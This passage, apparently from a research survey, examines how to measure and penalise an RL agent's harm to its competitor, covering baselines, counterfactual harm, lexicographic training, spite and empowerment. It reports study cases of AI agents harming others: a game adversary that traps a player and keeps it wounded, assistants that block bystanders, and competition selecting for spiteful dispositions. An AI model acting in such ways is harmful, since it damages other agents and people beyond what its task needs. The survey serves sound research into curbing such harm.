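**The starting state.** B begins with no apples, so nothing A does in the field can leave it with fewer. This baseline protects what B already has, such as its basket, but not its chance to win anything. A designer can instead use B's expected return from the starting state, as one of the reward functions in *Be Considerate* does for agents that take turns. When both agents play at once, that expected return depends on how A will play, so the designer must again choose a default policy for A.

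If the baseline is A doing nothing, B would pick all ten apples, so every apple A takes from the field counts as harm. B can never get more than ten, so the maximum in the formula never removes anything and the penalty exactly matches the plain weight. In most contests, doing nothing means forfeiting. A chess player who never moves loses on time, so against this baseline every winning move counts as harm to the opponent.

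**Stepwise inaction.** The designer can compare each action with skipping only that step. This standard is milder than waiting throughout, because A resumes competing after the pause. Suppose A and B always split the remaining apples 6:4. If A skips a pick, the apple stays in the field, and B can expect to get 0.4 of it. A's six picks then add up to a harm of 2.4, compared with 6 when the alternative is waiting throughout. However, the measured harm falls as A becomes more dominant. If A were fast enough to split the apples 9:1, each pick would reduce B's expected total by only 0.1, and the total harm would be 0.9, even though B would end up with a single apple.

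**The agent's absence.** Removing A from the field has the same effect as having it wait, but the two can differ in other games. In a race, for example, a car parked on the track is an obstacle. Removing a player from a two-player game may leave no result to compare with.

**The opponent's equilibrium value** is what B would get if both players chose their best strategies. A two-player zero-sum game has only one such value, so there is no need to choose among several. But if a hostile act is part of A's best strategy, the equilibrium value already includes its effect on B. In the foraging example, A's best option is to tag early, so B's equilibrium return is 1 and tagging does no harm by this measure. The baseline also penalises an agent for exploiting its opponent's mistakes. If perfect play in some game leads to a draw, a player can win only when its opponent errs, and every win takes the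 opponent below its equilibrium value.

The baseline can be what **an ordinary fair competitor** would leave B, which is four apples here. A can then forage without penalty at any weight, and a weight above 1/3 deters early tagging. This baseline also works in the constant-sum variant, where the plain weight failed. Tagging in that variant leaves B with three apples and gives A a score of 7 − λ, while foraging gives A 6, so A forages without tagging whenever λ is above 1.

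Using an ordinary competitor as the baseline gives the intended verdicts because the designer has already decided what counts as fair competition. The designer could get the figure of four apples by training a forager in a copy of the game without the tagging action, but removing that action assumes that tagging is foul. If the designer copies ordinary players instead, and ordinary players tag, then the baseline already includes the losses from tagging and they don't count as harm. Medicine often has a written standard, and Richens and colleagues suggest measuring negligence against a standard clinical policy. Some contests have something similar, such as the conventions that racing stewards use to assign fault for a collision. A new gridworld game has no such standard, so the designer has to invent one.

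The designer must also decide whether the baseline is a number or a policy. Suppose A learns to pick faster in the constant-sum variant and takes seven apples without tagging anyone. If the baseline is fixed at four apples for B, the returns of (7, 3) incur the same penalty as tagging, and at λ above 1, A does best to slow down. A fixed number therefore caps how far A may win. The designer can avoid this cap by defining the baseline as A's best play without tagging, so that B's reference return falls to three as A improves. The baseline then only forbids a list of methods and no longer limits how badly B may lose.

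### Harm that another player would have caused

*Counterfactual harm* defines harm for one agent taking one action and notes that its definitions can be extended to several agents and to sequences of actions. Some of its examples show how other agents make harm harder to judge. In one, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so under a simple comparison of outcomes with and without Alice's robbery, she did him no harm.

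The paper solves this by measuring harm along selected causal paths. To find the direct harm of Alice's robbery, it supposes that Alice had left Bob alone but holds Eve's behaviour fixed, so Eve still does not rob him. Bob would then still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him. The same method would work for a foraging game in which a third player, C, tags B whenever A does not. A simple comparison would find no harm in A's tag because C would have tagged B anyway, and if two agents both tagged on sight, it would excuse each because of the other. With C's behaviour held fixed, C still does not tag B, so A's tag counts as harm.

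But holding the other agents' behaviour fixed is not always right. In one of the paper's cases, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars and thereby stops Eve from stealing both. In another, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death, and Alice, who cannot save him, shoots him to give him a painless death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues conclude that an act's direct harm and its total effect are separate questions, and that the person asking must choose between them.

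The choice between measuring direct harm and total harm comes up constantly in a contest, because A affects B's score mostly through how B and others respond. If A forages near B and B wastes ten steps running away, only a measure of total harm counts the lost time.

### A default utility instead of a default action

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead set the baseline at a default utility, a level of well-being that a person could reasonably expect. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than this default. Causation here is contrastive, meaning that choosing this action rather than another must have caused this outcome rather than a better one. When testing for this, one can hold other facts fixed as they actually were.

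Beckers and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead. It would hit the car within 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to respond to an alert. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though much less severely than if it had done nothing. Bob still claims that the car harmed him and that he would have found a better way out if it had alerted him. In another example, a diagnostic system misses a tumour that a human would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human would have done. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues model such disputes as disagreements over the default, and consider it a strength of their definition that it makes the disagreement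 explicit.

In a contest, a default utility is the score a loser can fairly expect. If B's default is four apples, tagging harms B and ordinary foraging does not. But the default utility has the same problem as the fixed number above. If A picks faster and leaves B with three apples, A counts as harming B even though it only picked faster, because it could have waited and B would then have reached the default. A player nearly always has some move that would have given its opponent a higher score, so the causal test rules out very little and the verdict depends on the default utility.

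*Counterfactual harm* raises related objections. Treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would, but some patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2, so a definition that considers every available alternative counts treatment 1 as harmful. A definition that uses a default utility can also miss harm when something else offsets the loss. If Alice steals from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity, Bob ends up where he started and the definition does not count the theft as harm. Similarly, if A tagged B and a third player then gave B the missing apples, B would finish with its four apples and the tag would not count as harm.

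Beckers and colleagues criticise the use of a default action, partly because a standard treatment chosen as the default is harmless by definition, even when it injures the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the same treatment can be harmful compared with no treatment. This answer works for someone judging a single case, who can consider several defaults. But a training objective contains only one default, so it does not penalise any damage that default does to the opponent.

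### Whether harm gives a consistent ranking

Statisticians have questioned whether counterfactual harm is a coherent basis for decisions. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) presents a hypothetical case with three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
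| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

They call a treatment harmful to a patient if he ends up worse off than he would have under the alternative. Trial data show how often each outcome occurs under each option, but not how the same patient would have fared under both, so they give only a range for the share of patients harmed. Strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Yet weak antibiotics harm between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients compared with no treatment, so the same rule would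 then send the doctor back to no treatment.

The circle arises because this measure counts how many patients are worse off, not by how much. It treats being cured with side effects instead of without them as equal to dying instead of surviving. The formula in *Counterfactual harm* avoids the circle by using the size of the loss. By the harm-benefit decomposition, a switch whose benefit exceeds its harm raises expected utility, so a series of such switches cannot return to its starting point. The same reasoning applies to a competitor that changes its policy only when its own gain exceeds λ times the harm to its opponent. A circle could arise if a designer instead scored policies by how often they left the opponent worse off.

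The designer should be careful about updating the default, even when the measure accounts for the size of a loss. If each newly trained version of A becomes the default for the next, a loss to B is penalised once and then becomes part of the baseline.

Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, so that a treatment counts as harmful if patients do worse on average than under standard care. This always gives a consistent ranking and requires no information about what would have happened to each individual. But it treats the two treatments with 80% recovery rates as equally harmless, which is the result counterfactual harm was designed to avoid. The ranking also depends heavily on the utilities. One plausible set ranks strong antibiotics best and no treatment worst, and another reverses the order.

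*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends objectives that depend on what would have happened. It uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximising an expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two options, avoid circular preferences, keep its preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same third gamble, and respond smoothly to small changes in probability. The paper proves that counterfactual objectives satisfy all four axioms if each option is described by its full set of potential outcomes, including those that did not occur. Violations appear when options are described only by what actually happens.

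Koch and colleagues apply this to a puzzle from Gelman and Mikhaeil about Russian roulette, in which a player chooses between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. A utility that gives half as much credit for being saved by the safer gun as for being saved by the other recommends the more dangerous gun, which seems absurd. Koch and colleagues then use the same probabilities for a judge who can release an arrestee or demand cash bail. If the outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm the state causes than to harm it prevents might reasonably prefer release, even though bail leads to slightly fewer arrests overall.

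They reply to the charge of circularity that each pairwise comparison takes place in a different situation, because what might otherwise have happened is different each time. If an agent evaluates all its options together, its ranking cannot be circular. The drawback is that its preference between two options can depend on which others are in the set.

Koch and colleagues also confirm that data on separate outcomes are enough to compute a counterfactual objective only if the objective is a sum of terms that each involve a single potential outcome. The harm formula compares two potential outcomes inside a maximum, so in general it is not such a sum. With only two possible decisions, any objective that is such a sum recommends the same choices as some ordinary utility. Outside a simulator, a designer who wants to penalise counterfactual harm therefore has to make assumptions about how the outcomes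 are linked or settle for upper and lower bounds.

The axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent, and many baselines satisfy them. At λ = 2, A leaves the whole field to B if the default is waiting, and forages without tagging if the default is foraging. Both sets of preferences are consistent, so the designer needs another reason to choose between the baselines.

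## Counting only harm the agent did not need to cause

The designer might be able to choose a baseline by looking at A's own options, though consistency alone was not enough to choose one. On this view, harm is gratuitous when A could have done just as well for itself without causing it. The designer then needs to work out what A could have achieved while treating B better, and no longer has to decide what B deserved.

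### Excess harm

Write u₁(π) and u₂(π) for the returns that A and B can expect when A follows policy π and B's policy stays fixed. Let u₁* be the highest return A can get. Several policies may reach u₁*, and some may leave B better off than others. The excess harm of π is B's return under the least harmful of A's best policies, minus B's return under π. The designer can also require A to give up as much as δ of its own return to spare B, which gives

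E(π) = max{u₂(π′) : u₁(π′) ≥ u₁* − δ} − u₂(π).

A slack δ of zero gives a rule of strict necessity, under which A never has to give up anything. The agent then follows a policy within the slack that causes no excess harm. The results below are for the foraging example when A must choose one of its five options for the whole episode.

| Slack δ | What A does | Returns | Excess harm of tagging early | Excess harm of tagging late |
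|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 up to, but not including, 1 | Tags early | (7, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| 1 up to, but not including, 7 | Forages, with or without breaking the basket | (6, 4) | 3 | 2 |
| 7 or more | Waits | (0, 10) | 9 | 8 |

Strict necessity rules out late tagging, because A can do better, but allows early tagging, because A can't get a seventh apple any other way. A slack of 1 is enough to make A forage without tagging. A slack of 7 allows A to give up all seven apples, so it waits and collects none.

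The number is negative because late tagging is not one of A's best policies and leaves B with more than early tagging does. To judge an agent that plays below its best, the designer can limit the comparison to policies that earn the agent at least as much as its own. Late tagging then has an excess harm of 2 and the other four options have none, so this version measures the waste that the Pareto test could only detect.

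This view avoids the problem of reward scales, because rescaling B's rewards does not change which policies are within A's slack or which of them is best for B. The problem returns with two opponents, because the designer must decide how to compare their losses.

In a constant-sum game, every policy that reaches u₁* leaves B with the same return, so none of them causes unnecessary harm under strict necessity. The criterion has more effect when A's objective is coarser than the measure of B's loss. For example, if A only has to finish with more apples than B and can win by either foraging or tagging, strict necessity rules out tagging. It still allows A to build up a lead, because a better chance of winning raises u₁.

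### Training an agent to spare its opponent

A lexicographic ordering ranks options by one criterion and uses the next only to choose among those that do well on the first, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter before second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that do this with any number of reward functions. To minimise unneeded harm, a designer would put A's reward first and B's second.

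For small games, one of their algorithms uses tables of Q-values. With two rewards it works like this:

1. The agent keeps one table that estimates A's return after each action and another that estimates B's.
2. In each state, it finds the action with the highest value for A and keeps every action within a tolerance τ of that value.
3. Among these, it finds the highest value for B, again keeps the actions within τ, and picks one of them at random. It also explores with random actions, less and less often.
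4. It observes both rewards and the next state s′, and updates A's table towards r₁ + γ max Q₁(s′, a), as in ordinary Q-learning.
5. It updates B's table towards r₂ + γ max Q₂(s′, a), but takes this maximum only over actions that are good enough for A in s′.

Without the restriction in step 5, the values in B's table would depend on A being generous later at its own expense. For example, a state might get the value it would have if A were about to stop picking apples, which A will never do.

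Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than the gap between any two actions' values. They concede that a designer usually cannot know this gap in advance. For larger tolerances, they show that A's final return falls short of its best by at most τ/(1 − γ).

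Under this bound, limiting slack per step differs from limiting slack per episode. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per step limits A's total sacrifice to one point. But if A has only one chance to tag B early, A loses an apple at that step by skipping it, which exceeds the tolerance, so A will tag. A tolerance of 1 would prevent this, but would guarantee only that A loses at most 100 points, ten times the points available in the field. Skalse and colleagues also let the tolerance vary by state, which could help a designer who knows where the important choices occur.

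Their other algorithms treat the problem as constrained optimisation and adjust a neural network's parameters directly. Done one stage at a time, with a slack of δ, the procedure is:

1. Train A on its own reward until it stops improving, and record its return, k.
2. Set the new goal of maximising u₂, subject to u₁ ≥ k − δ.
3. Combine the goal and the constraint into one objective, u₂ + μ(u₁ − k + δ), where the multiplier μ starts at zero or above.
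4. Adjust the policy to raise this objective. After each step, add a small multiple of k − δ − u₁ to μ, but never let μ fall below zero.

When A's return drops below the floor, μ rises and training puts more weight on A's own return. B's return counts for more when A is above the floor, because μ then falls. Dividing the objective by μ gives u₁ + u₂/μ plus a constant, so 1/μ acts as a harm weight that training adjusts automatically. The floor is based on what A has learned, so how much harm counts as necessary depends on A's skill.

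Skalse and colleagues save time by running the stages together and learning faster on the more important reward. They also shrink the tolerance towards zero during training, but a designer who wants A to make real sacrifices would hold it at δ. Lexicographic training helps when nobody knows how well A can play, because it finds the best attainable return first, whereas an ordinary constrained problem requires the designer to specify the floor in advance.

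In a game with finitely many policies, a small enough harm weight can also produce strict necessity. Any positive λ below 1/3 does so in the foraging example. With the lexicographic method, the designer does not have to work out how small the weight must be.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* tests safety rather than competition, using agents that minimise a safety cost before they maximise reward. Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with three existing algorithms for constrained learning, using ten runs of each in three environments. In CartSafe, where an agent balances a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region, the lexicographic version of DQN earned the most reward among the safer methods. In GridNav, a large gridworld with unsafe squares, lexicographic DQN was the safest method but earned no reward, as could happen to a competitor that avoids harm by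 waiting. Two lexicographic policy-gradient methods were about as safe there as most of their rivals and earned the most reward. In the third environment, a busy intersection, no method had noticeably fewer collisions than random driving, though the agents did learn to earn more reward.

These results show that the algorithms can work with neural networks, but none of the three tasks has an opponent that learns. The convergence proofs assume an environment whose rules stay fixed. An opponent with a fixed policy fits this assumption, but one that adapts to A changes both A's best return and the harm needed to reach it.

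The methods also miss any harm that the measure of B's return leaves out. Foraging scores (6, 4) whether or not the agent also breaks B's basket. The table-based algorithm chooses at random between actions that tie, so an agent with one chance to break the basket would do so about half the time. A designer who notices the problem can count B's losses in later episodes or add a third reward for leaving B's equipment intact.

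### Large harm for a small gain

Strict necessity permits any amount of harm that is needed for a gain, however small. If early tagging earned A only a hundredth of an apple more than foraging and left B with nothing, A would still tag. Most people would call that gratuitous, even though A could not have got the extra hundredth any other way. A slack of 0.01 or more removes this case, and supporters of the view can say the slack adds the proportionality that the strict rule lacks.

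Slack limits how much A gives up, regardless of how much B loses. At δ = 1, A gives up an apple to save B three, but it would also give up an apple to save B a tenth of one. If tagging earned 1.1 apples more than every alternative, A would tag however badly B suffered. A harm weight instead applies a fixed penalty for each point B loses, but it doesn't limit how much A may have to give up. A designer could combine the two by applying a harm weight only to policies within the slack, but would then have to choose two numbers.

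In the foraging example, the choice of δ matters more if A can forage in some episodes and wait in others. Any δ from 1 up to 7 gives the same result when A has only the five original options. If A can mix them, its least harmful policy with a slack of 3 is to forage two-thirds of the time and wait the rest, for average returns of (4, 6). Each further point of slack moves another apple to B. A gives up as much of its own return as δ allows whenever giving up more would help B.

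In the constant-sum variant, early tagging gives (7, 3) and foraging gives (6, 4), so a slack of 1 makes A forage without tagging, which no plain weight could do. But if A could also pick more slowly and finish 5–5, a slack of 2 would make it do so. Slack does not distinguish points won by tagging from points won by speed, so A has to give up either kind if the slack is large enough.

Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the agent's expected return when the scale of that return is unknown. One-seventh would give the tolerance of 1 that the foraging example needs. A proportion is easier to apply across games, but using one does not justify asking a competitor to give up a seventh of its winnings rather than a tenth.

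Competition law faces a similar problem. A firm that cuts its prices or builds a better product also takes business from its rivals, and *Weyerhaeuser and the Search for Antitrust's Holy Grail* (2007) points out that it would be perverse to forbid this. Under one proposed solution, the "no economic sense" test, conduct passes if it would be profitable apart from its effect of excluding a rival. Early tagging fails this test, although it passes strict necessity, because A gets its seventh apple only by keeping B out of the field. Foraging passes, since A would want the apples whatever happened to B. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, which the department withdrew in 2009, describes several criticisms of the test. Profit from exclusion can be hard to separate from other profit, and the test works poorly when exclusion costs the firm very little. Conduct could also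 pass by earning a single dollar apart from its exclusionary effect while doing tremendous harm to competition, and strict necessity faces the same objection. The department preferred to ask whether the harm was disproportionate to the benefits. One commentator it quotes wondered whether a 55–45 split would be disproportionate enough, or whether it would take something like 75–25.

### Unneeded harm and spite

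Whether A needed to cause harm depends on its alternatives, while spite depends on its preferences. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) calls a person spiteful towards another if he is willing to make himself worse off to harm them. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, instead call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences.

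An agent can cause unneeded harm without spite. If early tagging is unavailable, a selfish A earns six apples whether or not it tags B late, so its reward gives it no reason to avoid the tag. It may tag out of habit or because its exploration happened to settle on that behavior. A spiteful agent can also behave exactly like a selfish one. In the foraging example, both tag early because doing so earns the tagger more apples.

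A test for spite therefore has to make the agent give up some of its own return to cause harm. Suppose A can choose only between (6, 4) and (5.5, 2), where the first number is A's return and the second is B's. A selfish agent chooses (6, 4). An agent that values each point of B's loss at s gives up 0.5 for a benefit of 2s, so it chooses the harmful option when s is above 0.25, or equivalently when its harm weight λ is below −0.25. An experimenter can test for weaker or stronger spite by changing how much A must give up. If A gives up only 0.1 and B still loses 2, any s above 0.05 is enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained agents make such choices.

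The test works cleanly only when the choice has no later consequences. If A and B will meet again, a selfish A might give up half an apple now to discourage B from cheating later. Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, and they say researchers still need a clear account of what counts as strong evidence for spite. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) agree that willingness to punish often sustains cooperation, but they consider vengefulness a crude way to achieve this and favour punishments calibrated to avoid unnecessary losses. Measuring excess harm is one way to calibrate them. If u₁ and u₂ include all later meetings, a punishment that deters cheating can raise A's return and count as needed, while any extra severity that deters nothing counts as excess.

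### Whether competition selects for spite

Training could favour a spiteful agent even if its designer never intended to create one. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that evolution selected for aggression, vengefulness and spite towards outsiders in humans, and argue that competitive training could do the same in machine-learning systems. This might happen because developers select systems on their performance relative to others, or because the systems have directly opposed objectives, such as controlling a limited resource. One work they cite, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), extends evolutionary reasoning to AI systems in general. The analogy has limits because developers, unlike natural selection, can plan which traits to select for.

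Relative scoring changes which acts are rewarded in the foraging example. A picks six apples either way, but foraging gives it a lead of two and late tagging gives it a lead of four. Relative scoring also rewards A for giving up half an apple to harm its rival, because (5.5, 2) is a lead of 3.5. The incentive weakens in larger groups, where most of the benefit goes to agents that did nothing. Suppose a developer ranks each of n agents by its score minus the average of the others' scores, and A can harm only one rival. If A gives up half an apple to make that rival lose two, the others' average falls by 2/(n − 1), which exceeds 0.5 only if there are fewer than five agents.

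Macé and colleagues describe this as spite acting as a direct proxy for reward. They worry that an agent trained where harming others raises its score may come to value the harm itself. They also suggest that agents could learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when it does not benefit them, or through a failure to generalise. For example, two agents might cooperate throughout training because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Neither betrays the other, so neither carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its excessive harshness.

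Spite can also be profitable as a commitment, if opponents know about it and back down. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, explain this with a model from earlier work in economics. Each player i chooses an action aᵢ and receives

uᵢ = aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ),

where m is a positive constant and κ measures how the other player's action affects i. When κ is negative, each player's action hurts the other, as when two firms sell into the same market and push down the price. Players maximise uᵢ + αuⱼ, but evolution selects them on uᵢ alone. If everyone knows everyone else's α and plays the resulting equilibrium, the only evolutionarily stable value is α = κ/(2 − κ). Here "stable" means that a population with this value can resist a small number of players with a different one.

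With κ = −1, the stable value is −1/3, which is spiteful. When m = 12, the equilibrium actions give a player of each type these payoffs.

| Player | Against a selfish opponent | Against a spiteful opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0) | 16 | 12.96 |
| Spiteful (α = −1/3) | 17.28 | 13.5 |

A spiteful player acts more aggressively, and a selfish opponent responds by reducing its action from 4 to 3.6. A spiteful player therefore does better than a selfish one against either type of opponent. But when both players are spiteful, each gets 13.5 instead of the 16 they would get if both were selfish. The choice between being spiteful and being selfish is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma.

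The result depends on strong assumptions. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* finds that spite is stable for a large set of parameters in this kind of game, but that only selfish preferences are stable when players have incomplete information. Opponents do not back down in response to spite they cannot detect. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that spite is no longer the only stable outcome if players can commit to a fixed action regardless of whom they face. If complicated strategies are penalized, the stable strategy in a single game is to play the ordinary equilibrium action.

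Spite can become stable again when the same agents play many different games. A general preference about other players' payoffs applies to every game, so the agent doesn't have to store a separate rule for each one. In numerical experiments, DiGiovanni and colleagues found that populations converged on such a preference when the penalty for game-specific rules was large enough. Whether the preference was altruistic or spiteful depended on the mix of games. A neural network trained on many contests might also be pushed towards general dispositions, but this is a guess, because the model describes evolving populations rather than gradient-based training.

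Hammond and colleagues say it is still largely unknown whether relative rewards make agents more prone to conflict than absolute ones. Macé and colleagues already recommend selecting agents on absolute performance as an easy precaution, though they are not confident that developers can reliably reduce spite in systems whose goals have gone wrong. Absolute scoring removes the reward for choosing (5.5, 2) over (6, 4), but it does not remove the advantage of spite as a commitment. In the table above, a spiteful player among selfish ones earns 17.28 instead of 16, so selection on absolute payoffs would also favour spite. Macé and colleagues also suggest leaving out training games in which one player's aggression makes it worthwhile for the other to retreat. A designer training an agent to compete in a shared market cannot do that, because the market is itself such a game.

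## Protecting the opponent's ability to act rather than its score

A designer who wants to protect B's basket can count B's returns in later episodes, but must then predict them. Another approach is to protect B's ability to act rather than its score. A may then take every apple in the field, as long as B can still move, pick and carry when the contest ends.

The designer then doesn't need to know what B values or on what scale, which was the main difficulty with weighting B's losses. The approach can also distinguish between outcomes in zero-sum games, because two wins with the same score can leave the loser in very different conditions.

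### Measuring options in bits

The usual measure of an agent's options is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the idea, define it as the capacity of a channel that runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later perceives. Let X be the action and S′ the later observation. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information between X and S′ is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation:

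I(X; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | X).

Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways of choosing the action:

Emp(s) = max over p(x) of I(X; S′), starting from state s.

Suppose B stands in the open and can step north, south, east or west. Each step puts it on a different square, so the action determines the outcome and H(S′ | X) = 0. If B picks the four steps equally often, H(S′) = log₂ 4, and B has 2 bits of empowerment. If A fences B in so that no step moves it, only one outcome remains and B has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. In any deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so halving that number always removes one bit.

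The maximum matters when many actions have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent picks uniformly at random, it takes the other action so rarely that the mutual information is below 0.1 bits. Putting half the probability on that action gives 1 bit, which matches the agent's two real choices.

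Looking several steps ahead means treating each sequence of actions as a single action, so five possible moves over three steps give 125 sequences. When outcomes are partly random, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum by repeatedly shifting probability towards sequences whose outcomes differ most from the average. The resulting distribution only scores the state and, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out, does not predict what anyone will do. B therefore has the same empowerment whether or not it ever uses its options.

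### An adversary that minimises options

If empowerment measures something worth protecting, an agent that tries to reduce it should look hostile. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built adversaries for a dungeon game on this principle. Their policy also uses transfer empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's later observations. By default, the adversary chooses the action that maximises

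0.5 × its own empowerment − 0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.1 × its transfer empowerment to the player.

The last term keeps the adversary close enough to affect the player. In earlier work, Guckelsberger and Salge had given the player's empowerment a positive weight to create companions. The adversary moves after the player and chooses as follows:

1. It works out which states each of its actions could lead to.
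2. In each of these states, it computes the player's empowerment over the next three steps.
3. It simulates the player's next move, treating all the player's actions as equally likely.
4. It computes its own empowerment and its transfer empowerment in the states that follow, again over three steps.
5. It takes the action with the highest weighted sum.

An injury often doesn't reduce what a character can do within three steps, so the researchers linked health to the success of actions. When a character has a fraction h of its full health, each action succeeds with probability h, and a failed action changes nothing. Suppose a character can only stay put or step forward. At full health it has 1 bit of empowerment. At half health the step fails half the time, which reduces its empowerment to 0.32 bits.

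In the first experiment, a wall with a gap at each end divided an arena between the two characters. An adversary with a ranged attack stayed in its half and killed the player with two shots if the player entered it. When the researchers cut the weight on the adversary's own empowerment to almost nothing and changed the weight on the player's empowerment to −1, the adversary chased the player and shot at it. When they gave the player a ranged attack too, the adversary with default weights dodged and kept its distance.

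The second experiment used a platform surrounded by lava. An adversary that could only move stood in the player's way, while one that could push shoved the player into the lava and blocked its way back. When the adversary could also heal the player, it still pushed the player in, but healed it whenever it was about to die and kept its health too low to get back to the platform. Keeping the player alive raised the adversary's own empowerment by giving it something to control. With less weight on its own empowerment, the adversary let the player die. In other versions, a flying adversary escaped over the lava and returned to shoot, and a wounded one took over a recharging tile, pushing the player off if necessary.

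In the third experiment, the adversary stood near triggers that fired distant turrets. It fired each turret as the player walked past it, then left the triggers and attacked directly when the player came near the passage between them. When the adversary had less health, it stayed where it was and shot from a distance.

The policy contains no term for score or victory, and the adversary could not perceive whether anyone had won. Minimising the player's options was enough to produce chasing, trapping and killing. The healing case is particularly useful for comparing measures because a penalty on lost health would credit the adversary for each heal, even though the player never regains the ability to leave.

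The study is qualitative, and the researchers picked the scenarios and weights that produced the largest differences in behaviour. The link between health and actions also contributed to the results, though the researchers argue that a long enough lookahead would make it unnecessary. The experiment also doesn't show that the opposite policy would avoid only gratuitous harm, because fighting is a normal part of a dungeon game and fair attacks reduced the player's empowerment as well as cruel ones.

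### Agents that increase another's options

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed using empowerment to make robots protect their human partners. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, by Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques, tests a simpler version of the idea. A helper earns reward according to how much choice a second agent, the leader, has. The researchers measure choice by the number of states the leader can reach in n steps, the entropy of its state n steps ahead, or the entropy of its next action. Unlike empowerment, these measures do not require a simulator for trying out the leader's actions.

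In one gridworld, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door, and helpers that looked far enough ahead did so. In another, the apple lay at the end of a corridor. A helper with a short lookahead blocked the entrance because the leader would have few options in a dead end, so the leader never got the apple. This failure would matter in a contest too, because an agent often has to give up options to get what it wants. If A protects B's options at every step, it may stop B from using them.

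Two larger tests went better. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the leader earned about as much as it did with a helper trained directly on the leader's reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the helpers learned faster because the leader's choice changes at every step, while being caught is rare. Apart from a small penalty for crossing the edge of the arena, the helpers' reward depended only on the leader's choice, so they lost no reward by obstructing the pursuers.

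In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an LLM coding assistant. They trained the model to continue a program only while the next text is predictable, and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a user study, the 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The result suggests that a rough stand-in for empowerment can be useful outside gridworlds, but each programmer worked alone, so the assistant could not take options from anyone else.

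### When one person's options come at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how helping a user affects a bystander. In a 5 × 5 grid, an assistant learned to help the user by moving boxes while the bystander pursued its own goals. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than it would have been had the assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of two types of assistant. One type maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

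| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, maximising the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment, inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason to hurt the bystander. One stayed on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the episode, and others built a narrow passage and stood in it. The choice of objective mattered most for the most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, while one maximising empowerment already planned for a bystander that moved at random.

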